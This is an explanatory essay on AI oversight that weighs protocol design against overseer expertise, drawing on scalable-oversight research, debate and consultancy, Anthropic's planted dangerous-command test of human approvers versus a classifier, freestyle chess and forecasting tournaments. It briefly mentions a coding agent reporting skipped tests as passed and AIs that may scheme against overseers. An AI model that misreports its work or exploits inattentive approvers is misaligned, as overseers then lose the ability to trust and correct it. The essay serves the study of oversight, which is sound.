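# Does the design of an oversight protocol matter more than the overseer's expertise?

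## What is being compared when protocol is set against expertise?

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether its output is acceptable. The overseer is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker model that people trust more than the one being supervised. An organisation that wants better decisions can choose overseers who know the subject, such as oncologists for advice about cancer. It can also keep its current overseers and give them a better protocol, or procedure, for questioning the AI, checking its claims and combining several verdicts. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

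The idea that a good procedure can make up for less expertise is older than language models. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, concluded from tournaments in which people played with computers that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a poor process. AI developers would benefit greatly from substituting procedure for expertise in oversight, because they need many judgments and have trouble getting them from experts.

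### Why expert verdicts run short

Developers use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported a weakness in this method. As ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot. Developers can use an AI judge instead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as natural for a lab to let its previous model judge the next one, but the judge is then the weaker model, so the same difficulty remains. Evaluation also needs verdicts, because measuring how often a model is right requires answers that someone will vouch for. People also give verdicts when they approve work. Coding agents ask permission before they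 run certain commands, and engineers decide whether a proposed change goes into the codebase.

Experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) predicts that expert supervision will cost more as model outputs grow more complex. Paying more does not solve the whole problem, because each expert knows only a narrow field. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease but cannot name the disease the patient has. They show how to use such partial verdicts. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the one option in his or her field is correct.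 If a model answers a share A of the questions correctly and each question has K options, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "not this one" verdicts as full answers to estimate A with the same precision. For a model that is right on 80% of four-option questions, 3,500 of these verdicts give the same precision as 1,000 full answers.

An engineer can apply little expertise to a code change they have no time to read, and reviewers may run short of time before they run short of knowledge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

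### What counts as a protocol and what counts as expertise

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that determines what the overseer sees, in what order and with what help, and how several verdicts are combined into one. In ad hoc oversight, the overseer chooses how to use the AI and how to check it, as when Bowman and colleagues let participants question a chat assistant in any way they liked. Ad hoc oversight still has a structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a judge who hears a single advocate. An experiment that compares a protocol with ad hoc use therefore compares a designed arrangement with an undesigned one, which may happen to work well.

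"Expertise" is a looser term than "protocol" and can refer to three things. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the AI's output, such as a pharmacologist's knowledge of drug interactions. Procedural skill is the ability to run a checking or forecasting procedure on any subject, such as breaking a claim into parts that can fail separately, or stating a probability and revising it. Familiarity with the model is knowledge of how a particular AI system tends to go wrong. A programmer who has used one coding agent for a year may know that it reports skipped tests as passed, while a better programmer who is new to the agent may not. The law already covers this last kind of knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, though the article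 is vague about how much understanding is enough.

Experiments often vary access to information rather than specialised knowledge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the "experts" are AI models that can read a science-fiction story, and the "non-experts" are judges who cannot, so even a professor of literature would count as a non-expert. Bowman and colleagues used both meanings of "non-expert" in one study. Participants lacked specialised knowledge on one task, which used exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. On the other task they lacked only time, with five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. Getting hidden passages in front of a capable reader is an easier problem than equipping a layman to judge an argument in pharmacology, and a protocol's success at the first is little evidence that it would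 succeed at the second.

A novice is most usefully defined as a person without domain expertise in the task, who may still have plenty of procedural skill. If researchers spend a week training novices to run a protocol and then compare them with experts who have had no preparation, they have changed the procedure, the skill and the familiarity with the model together, and they cannot tell from the result which one helped.

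### A two-by-two design

The cleanest comparison would vary protocol and expertise independently. Researchers would recruit novices and experts, assign half of each group to ad hoc oversight and half to a protocol, show everyone the same AI outputs, and score their verdicts against known answers. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example | Ad hoc | Structured | Gain from protocol |
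|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Expert | 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| Gain from expertise | 13 points | 10 points | |

On average the protocol adds 13.5 points and expertise adds 11.5. A novice with the protocol scores 70%, and an expert without it scores 68%. The gap between them always equals the difference between the two average effects (here 13.5 − 11.5 = 2 points), because the other two cells of the table cancel out of the subtraction. The novice with the protocol still scores ten points below an expert with it, so the comparison only guides a choice for someone who cannot have both.

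A two-point difference is also hard to detect. An experiment would need about 8,400 independent verdicts in each of the two cells to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 70% from 68% at the usual 5% significance level. Bowman and colleagues used 100 questions per task and analysed the answers of four participants on each. Studies of that size can reveal gaps of ten points or more, but a near-tie in one of them should be treated as inconclusive.

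Which factor matters more depends on how far the researchers vary each one. If they replace their experts with leading specialists who score 76% ad hoc, the structured novice loses by six points, even though the protocol is unchanged. The novice also loses by six if they keep the original experts but test a weaker protocol that lifts novices only to 62%. Years of training and steps of procedure have no common unit, so a claim that one outweighs the other applies only to the experts, protocol and task tested. Cost per verdict is the nearest thing to a shared scale. If an expert's hour costs ten times a novice's, a structured novice who comes close to the ad hoc expert's accuracy may be better value, provided the protocol doesn't add enough hours to cancel the saving.

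### The AI's own score

Now suppose that the AI, unchecked, is right 82% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in any of the four cells. If the overseer's verdict replaces the AI's answer, even the expert with the protocol lowers accuracy by two points, and the comparison between 70% and 68% shows only which condition lowers it less.

A study therefore needs to report how well the human and the AI each do alone. Comparing their joint score with the human's shows whether the AI helped, and comparing it with the AI's shows whether the human contributed anything. Complementarity means that the two together beat whichever is stronger alone, which may be the human or the AI. If the experts had scored 85% unaided, for example, beating the AI's 82% would not have been enough to show complementarity.

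How useful CriticGPT appears depends on the baseline. OpenAI built this model in 2024 as a critic, an AI that looks for faults in another AI's answer and reports them to the overseer. OpenAI reported that people reviewing code with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the same work as a case in which the critic improved individual reviewers, but the human-AI team did not outperform the model alone. Both descriptions are fair, although the team did invent fewer bugs than the model alone.

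*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger and starker comparison. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two on each command would have stopped only 943. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own projects, which probably made them careless, but the margin is too wide for either fact to explain all of it. From the testers' results alone, a reader might have concluded that they needed better training or a better prompt.

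### Sandwiching, consultancy and debate

Sandwiching is an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model on questions whose answers experts already know. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts work without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra but replaced the experts with a benchmark's answer key. This simplification makes the experiment cheap but leaves the expert row of the two-by-two table empty.

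In consultancy, one AI (the consultant) argues to a judge for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it, right or wrong. The judge is the overseer in the experiment and gives the final verdict. Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) assigns the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

Open consultancy lets the AI argue for the answer it prefers. The post *Open consultancy* defends the method even for AIs that may be scheming against their overseers, as long as developers train them to be as convincing as possible. A judge who always agrees with the AI scores whatever the AI would have scored alone, which is 82% in the invented example. Results from the two kinds of consultancy are hard to compare because always agreeing may be the best available policy in open consultancy but ruins the judge's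 accuracy in the other kind.

In debate, two AIs argue over an answer before a judge, who picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) summarises the theoretical work since then as a search for rules under which a debate provably leads the judge to the correct answer.

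### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Two overseers can have the same accuracy even though only one of them catches any flawed answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, an overseer who accepts everything is right 900 times, for an accuracy of 90%. An overseer who catches 45 of the flawed answers but wrongly rejects 45 of the sound ones is also right 900 times.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, separates the two things at work here. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. Bias, which the theory calls the criterion, is how much evidence of a fault the overseer wants before rejecting. If H is the share of flawed answers that the overseer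 rejects, F the share of sound answers that he or she wrongly rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that an overseer leans towards rejecting answers. The second overseer above has H = 0.45 and F = 0.05, which gives d′ of about 1.5 and c of about 0.9. A third, far more suspicious overseer catches 95 of the 100 flawed answers but also rejects 495 of the 900 sound ones. This overseer's accuracy is only 50%, but d′ is also about 1.5, so the two are equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones and differ in how readily they reject.

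A protocol can change how readily an overseer rejects work without improving its ability to tell good work from bad. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how detailed an account of its own checking the recommending assistant attached. The overseers caught between 99% and 100% of the errors regardless of the account's detail, helped by the fact that the evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the page. However, the most susceptible overseer wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account attached and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for the two strongest models in the test barely changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds a similar effect in people: the form in which an AI offers help can change how much evidence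 human analysts demand, and which errors they make, while their overall performance stays level.

No single line between accepting and rejecting an answer is right in every setting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person taking an AI's advice and finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The right line also depends on the share of flawed answers. Suppose the novices' 15-point gain in the invented table came from greater suspicion, in a consultancy experiment where half the answers were wrong. If the same novices judged a system that errs one time in ten, much of the gain could turn into a loss.

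Approval prompts show the opposite tendency. Anthropic's users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than routine commands do, so inattention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the testers in the dangerous-command experiment blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and they cannot have lost their knowledge of programming in an afternoon.

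### Use in production

Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI, whose talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* presents the company's automated code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, would presumably disagree. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, that it handled more than 100,000 external changes a day by October 2025, and that 52.7% of its comments lead the author to change the code. They also call CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment, though OpenAI had announced in 2024 that it was starting to use such critics in rating training data.

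The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a protocol. A critic that reports to a human before the human decides is a light protocol, and OpenAI uses one daily. Its designers deliberately let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. Bodkin and colleagues appear to be right about debate and consultancy. The debate training that Kenton and colleagues describe is a research experiment on mathematics problems with a small model as judge.

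Much of the oversight labs have deployed in 2026 takes the human out of individual decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place. In August, Anthropic made its classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

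## Did freestyle chess show that process beats skill?

Kasparov's conclusion rests mainly on one event, the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, held on the Playchess server in May and June 2005. In freestyle chess, entrants can play alone or in teams and use any outside help, including chess programs (engines), databases, books and grandmasters.

An anonymous entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7. It then won the main event, where grandmasters and two versions of the specialised chess computer Hydra joined the field, with 6.5 out of 8. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that ZackS finished a full point ahead of the field both times. After two knock-out matches, ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and computers. Some spectators guessed that Kasparov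 was choosing ZackS's moves. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified ZackS as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. The US Chess Federation rated Cramton at 1685 and Stephen at just under 1400, while grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the win to the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He ranked a weak player with a machine and a better process above both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process (reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010).

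### What the winners did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mostly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move, they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on moves the engines agreed on. They divided the candidates between them and explored each one separately. When either found a promising continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

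They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain types of position. Engines of the time searched a limited number of moves ahead and missed whatever lay just beyond, a problem known as the horizon effect. An operator can get round this by playing a line forward on the board and letting the engine search again from there. The pair listed their ability to overcome the effect among their main strengths.

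They did much of the work before the games. In the third game of the final they switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and picked a move order that drew Dobrov, as they had expected, into the variation he had studied most. Their sixteenth move, a pawn advance, came from a correspondence game played a few months earlier. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, because the rules added 15 seconds per move, while Dobrov had used several minutes.

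They relied on their own chess judgment as well as procedure. At move 23 nearly every engine line favoured a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. Cramton had played for about nine years and coached a small school team, so the two were novices only compared with grandmasters. Their method also had weaknesses. They ran short of time in very complicated positions, and in the quarter-final they reached a position they thought was probably lost.

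### Does Kasparov's conclusion follow?

Luck is a poor explanation for ZackS's win. The final alone proves little, because only one of its games was decisive. But if all 43 entries in the main event had been equally strong, ZackS, having won the qualifier, would have had a one in 43 chance of coming first again and a one in eight chance of then winning three knock-out matches, or about one in 340 overall. ZackS was almost certainly better than most of the field, though it is harder to say why.

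Grandmasters with computers also did very well. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using engines, and the three semi-finalists other than ZackS were all grandmasters. With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. If ZackS had lost its semi-final, the same tournament would have supported the conclusion that skill beats process.

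Kasparov's formula also depends on the grandmasters having used a worse process, and there is very little evidence that they did. Most of the successful teams did not disclose their methods. The grandmasters' losses don't establish that their process was worse, because the teams also differed in hardware, engines, preparation and number of people. The comparison with machines was also imperfect, because Hydra's operators had installed the software on their larger machine two days before the event and had not fully tested it.

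Every team in the tournament was also working ad hoc, and nobody tested whether ZackS's good working habits would work for a second team. Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. That experience gave him a great deal of procedural skill and an unusual familiarity with the particular engines, both of which a beginner with a written copy of the pair's method would have lacked. ChessBase reported that Cramton reached another freestyle final in 2008 under a different name, which again fits either a good method or a practised operator.

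A larger study supports part of what Kasparov said. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players across conventional chess, "centaur" chess (in which people play with engines) and engine chess (in which people only select and tune the engines). In conventional games, a rating 183 points (one standard deviation) higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In 905 centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a slight one on avoiding defeat, but a record in earlier centaur events that was one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Players who had used more different engines also lost less often, which is consistent with ZackS's habit of comparing engines.

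Chess skill still mattered a little in centaur games. Facing a higher-rated opponent reduced a player's chance of winning, though the coefficient was a tenth of its size in conventional chess. A good centaur record could also reflect advantages other than a good method, such as faster hardware or longer preparation. Still, these results are much better evidence than one tournament that skill with engines can displace skill at chess. They support picking or training people who are good at working with the machine, but no freestyle event tested whether a protocol can give that skill to someone who lacks it.

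### Teams against engines alone

Kasparov's formula also ranks the team above a strong computer alone, which is a claim of complementarity. Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, tested it in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He collected 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, including 850 from the eight PAL/CSS events of 2005 to 2008, and assessed the moves with a later engine, Stockfish 4. He measured how often the players chose the move Stockfish rated best, and how much worse their other moves were by its evaluation. He calculated that difference both in raw terms and in proportion to how lopsided the position already was.

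Regan compared the freestyle performances with 849 by computers alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by matching moves, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They were slightly behind the computers when ranked by average error, on both versions of the measure. Both results can be true because a team can find the best move more often but make larger errors when it misses.

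The computers with the lowest average error played in a series of long engine matches. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had between 60 and 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds per move, so the engines may have done better partly because they had more time. Regan had also removed a bias that had favoured the teams in his earlier study. That study judged moves by comparing them with those of the engine Rybka 3, which would have made the teams' moves look better than they were because many teams had played with older versions of Rybka.

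In his 2013 Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?*, the economist Tyler Cowen took the data as support for human-machine teams, stressing how many of the most accurate games on record came from them. That is a fair reading of the move-matching figures but not of the error figures. He also said programs might fairly soon be so good that adding a human would bring no advantage.

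### What people added as engines improved

Humans contributed a lot in 2005. The smaller Hydra, with 16 processors and no human help, scored 3.5 out of 8. Dieb Fritz, the only unaided machine in the quarter-finals, lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. The grandmaster pursued a long-term plan that engines of the time handled badly.

Two years later the margin was much smaller. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, had come first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, and the international master Iweta Rajlich won the final as a team using engines, while Mission Control finished sixth. In 2017 an engine won the Ultimate Challenge freestyle tournament,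 and the best human-machine team came third.

Correspondence chess offers more recent evidence. Players in the world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) may use engines freely and can spend days or weeks on a move, so human guidance has ample opportunity to make a difference. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. He had spent thousands of hours trying to win a game through play, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributed one of his wins to what must have been a clerical error by his opponent, and the other to an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final had an ordinary decisive result.

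The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), all ten wins came about because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. Ten people shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. According to Tani's report of the same title for 2026, 54% of the games had finished by 23 August, and all of them were drawn. Across the two finals, about 180 games have been drawn, and no one has won a game by playing better.

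These draws show that differences between the human players no longer affect the result. They do not show that the players add nothing to their engines, because chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, and no amount of skill can beat a perfect defence. The finals also had no unaided engine for comparison. A better test would start from positions where one side is already in trouble, so that one player has a chance to win and the other has to work for a draw. The ICCF has begun a trial event of this kind. A contributor to Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) explained that otherwise "it would all be draws", and one of the participants was glad to be in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

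ZackS's method depended on engines that made mistakes two patient amateurs could find. The amateurs corrected errors caused by the horizon effect, and used disagreements between Shredder and Fritz to decide where to look. Stronger engines made fewer such mistakes, so a good process and chess skill both became less valuable. How far this applies outside chess depends on where an AI still makes errors.

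### How chess differs from most oversight

Chess gave Stephen unusually good conditions for learning. Each of his 10,000 engine games ended in a clear win, loss or draw, usually within an hour or two, and he could go back and see which engine had misjudged the position. An overseer who approves a medical recommendation or a change to a large codebase may wait months to learn whether it was sound, or may never find out. Under those conditions, people can repeat a checking procedure thousands of times without getting better at it. Krakowski and colleagues likewise acknowledge that chess, the setting they studied, is well defined and involves less uncertainty than most strategic business decisions.

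Chess engines also aren't designed to persuade. Fritz displayed a number and a sequence of moves, and its programmers built it to win games, not to get users to accept its advice. When Fritz 8 rated Dobrov's position slightly better late in the decisive game, Cramton and Stephen had only a mistaken number to overrule. RLHF, by contrast, can favour convincing answers over correct ones. An overseer of a language model may therefore have to reject a fluent argument for the wrong answer, which freestyle players never had to practise.

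## What do forecasting tournaments say about method and subject knowledge?

Political experts, unlike chess players, may wait years to learn whether they were right. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would follow it, which made it unclear what "expert" even meant. Tetlock began asking professionals to estimate the probability of events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), he found that the experts often struggled to beat a simple statistical model or chance.

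Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also compared specialists with professionals forecasting outside their field. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Some knowledge of politics helped, but specialising further added little. Style of thinking made more difference than specialisation. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

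Nobody had given these professionals a method, so the study could not show whether a better procedure would have helped them, or helped people who knew less.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set out to test forecasting methods. It ran four yearly tournaments in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää (2023) counts more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project, beat the other groups, and ran randomised experiments among their own volunteers.

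IARPA scored the groups with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the sum of the squares. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who puts an event at 90%:

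if it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it does not: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

The project randomly assigned people to training and to ways of working. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events (a reference class) had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Some forecasters worked alone, and others in online teams, where they shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. In the second year, the project named the top 2% from the first year (60 people) superforecasters and put them in five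 elite teams.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, at three stages in the life of a question.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

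In the middle weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training lowered it by 18%, and combining the two lowered it by 28%. Superforecasters' error was another third lower than that of the trained teams. The training effect was small but consistent. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. Training helped people less if they already had a team, and in the first week of a question, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

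Training and teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, which are each part of a Brier score, so these gains were more than a change in caution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, much like sensitivity in an overseer, and the superforecasters owed much of their lead to it.

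A good method can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, about the score for a steady forecast of 15%, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who averaged 1.31. But an event with a true probability of 15% happens about one time in seven, so one such case can't show whether the method was at fault.

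### How much of it was talent?

The largest effect in the table is also the hardest to interpret, because the project chose the superforecasters for their track record. It had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who worked alone, so we cannot separate the effect of talent from the effect of working with other strong forecasters. The superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answering an average of 95 questions, against 61.

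Luck was not the main explanation, because the first-year winners' scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as lucky scores should have. Mellers (2015) concludes in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. In other words, the project's biggest gain came from picking people with procedural skill and giving them a place to use it.

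As a group, these forecasters knew more about politics than the general public. The project required a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds of its volunteers had some postgraduate training. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that political knowledge still predicted accuracy within this group, along with intelligence and open-mindedness. They illustrate why with a question about whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A newcomer might read that most members were in favour and expect a quick vote, while someone who knew the institution would also know how easily powerful states could delay one.

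The tournament therefore gives better evidence about procedure than about expertise. The project randomly assigned forecasters to training and teams, but it only measured the knowledge they already had, and knowledgeable people may differ from others in many other ways. It also never ran the full two-by-two comparison of procedure and expertise.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and what would help them depends on the reason. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts and illustrates them with a forecaster who must predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads.

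Suppose forecasters must estimate the chance that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. Before either toss, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first result should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts contain information because they vary with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60% instead. Those forecasts are biased because they average 30%, which is too high. A third forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't know that one came from an unrelated coin. This forecaster will say 0% or 100%, and much of the variation will be noise, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome.

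On the Brier score, the forecaster who knows nothing averages 0.375, and the one who knows the first toss averages 0.25. The noisy forecaster has as much real information as the second but averages 0.5, which is worse than the score of the forecaster who knows nothing. Noise can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a person's knowledge.

For real questions, the model treats an event as happening when the sum of all relevant signals, Z, is above zero. If S is the forecaster's reading of those signals, then

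bias = E[S] − E[Z]

information = Cov(S, Z)

noise = Var(S) − Cov(S, Z)

where E is an average, Var a variance, and Cov the covariance, or how far two quantities move together. To estimate the three parts, the researchers have to assume that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, since people who did know would correct for them.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that training, teaming and selection each worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, Entropic Thoughts' summary of the paper, training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot, however far off the event was. Teamwork also added information when the event was near and reduced bias when it was distant. For the superforecasters, Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* likewise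 puts lower noise first, followed by less bias and more or better information. Good Judgment grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, but here it is describing the published research.

This finding gives some support to replacing knowledge with procedure, because people can become more consistent without learning anything new about the subject. However, the model counts attention to irrelevant signals as noise, and knowing which signals are irrelevant is a large part of expertise. An experienced diplomat who ignores a meaningless threat and a careful amateur who averages out its effect would both appear less noisy in the model. The result therefore shows which kind of error fell, but not whether knowledge helped reduce it.

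### When averaging helps

The easiest way to reduce noise is to average several people's forecasts. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging works better when the forecasters make different mistakes.

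Suppose that K judges each make an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are K variances of size v and K(K − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing the sum of the errors by K to get their mean divides its variance by K², so

variance of the mean = [Kv + K(K − 1)rv] / K² = v[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

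If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to v/K. If the judges all make the same error, r is 1 and the variance stays at v no matter how many judges there are.

If five novices' estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points, v is 0.2², or 0.04. With independent errors, the variance of their average is 0.008, and the typical error is about 9 points. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.04 × 3 / 5 = 0.024, and the typical error is about 15.5 points. An expert who is typically off by 15 points would be much less accurate than the first panel but slightly more accurate than the second. Adding more novices with correlated errors would not help much, since even an unlimited number of them would typically be off by about 14 points. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

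Teamwork therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, since people who discuss a question may come to make the same mistakes. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their results strongly disconfirmed the view that forecasters should stay independent. But the scores in the table are for individuals, so they show that discussion made each person more accurate, not whether a team's average beats the average of equally many people working apart. If discussion lowered v from 0.04 to 0.03 but raised r from 0.3 to 0.6, every member of a panel of five would improve, but the variance of their average would rise from 0.0176 to 0.0204. The same arithmetic applies to a jury that votes on a debate between AIs.

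The project's best method of combining forecasts gave more weight to some forecasters than to others, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremising. This last step can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, each find a different and independent piece of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and get about 93%. If the three had all read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremising would be a mistake. An organisation that pools its overseers' verdicts therefore needs to know how much of their evidence overlaps to decide whether to extremise.

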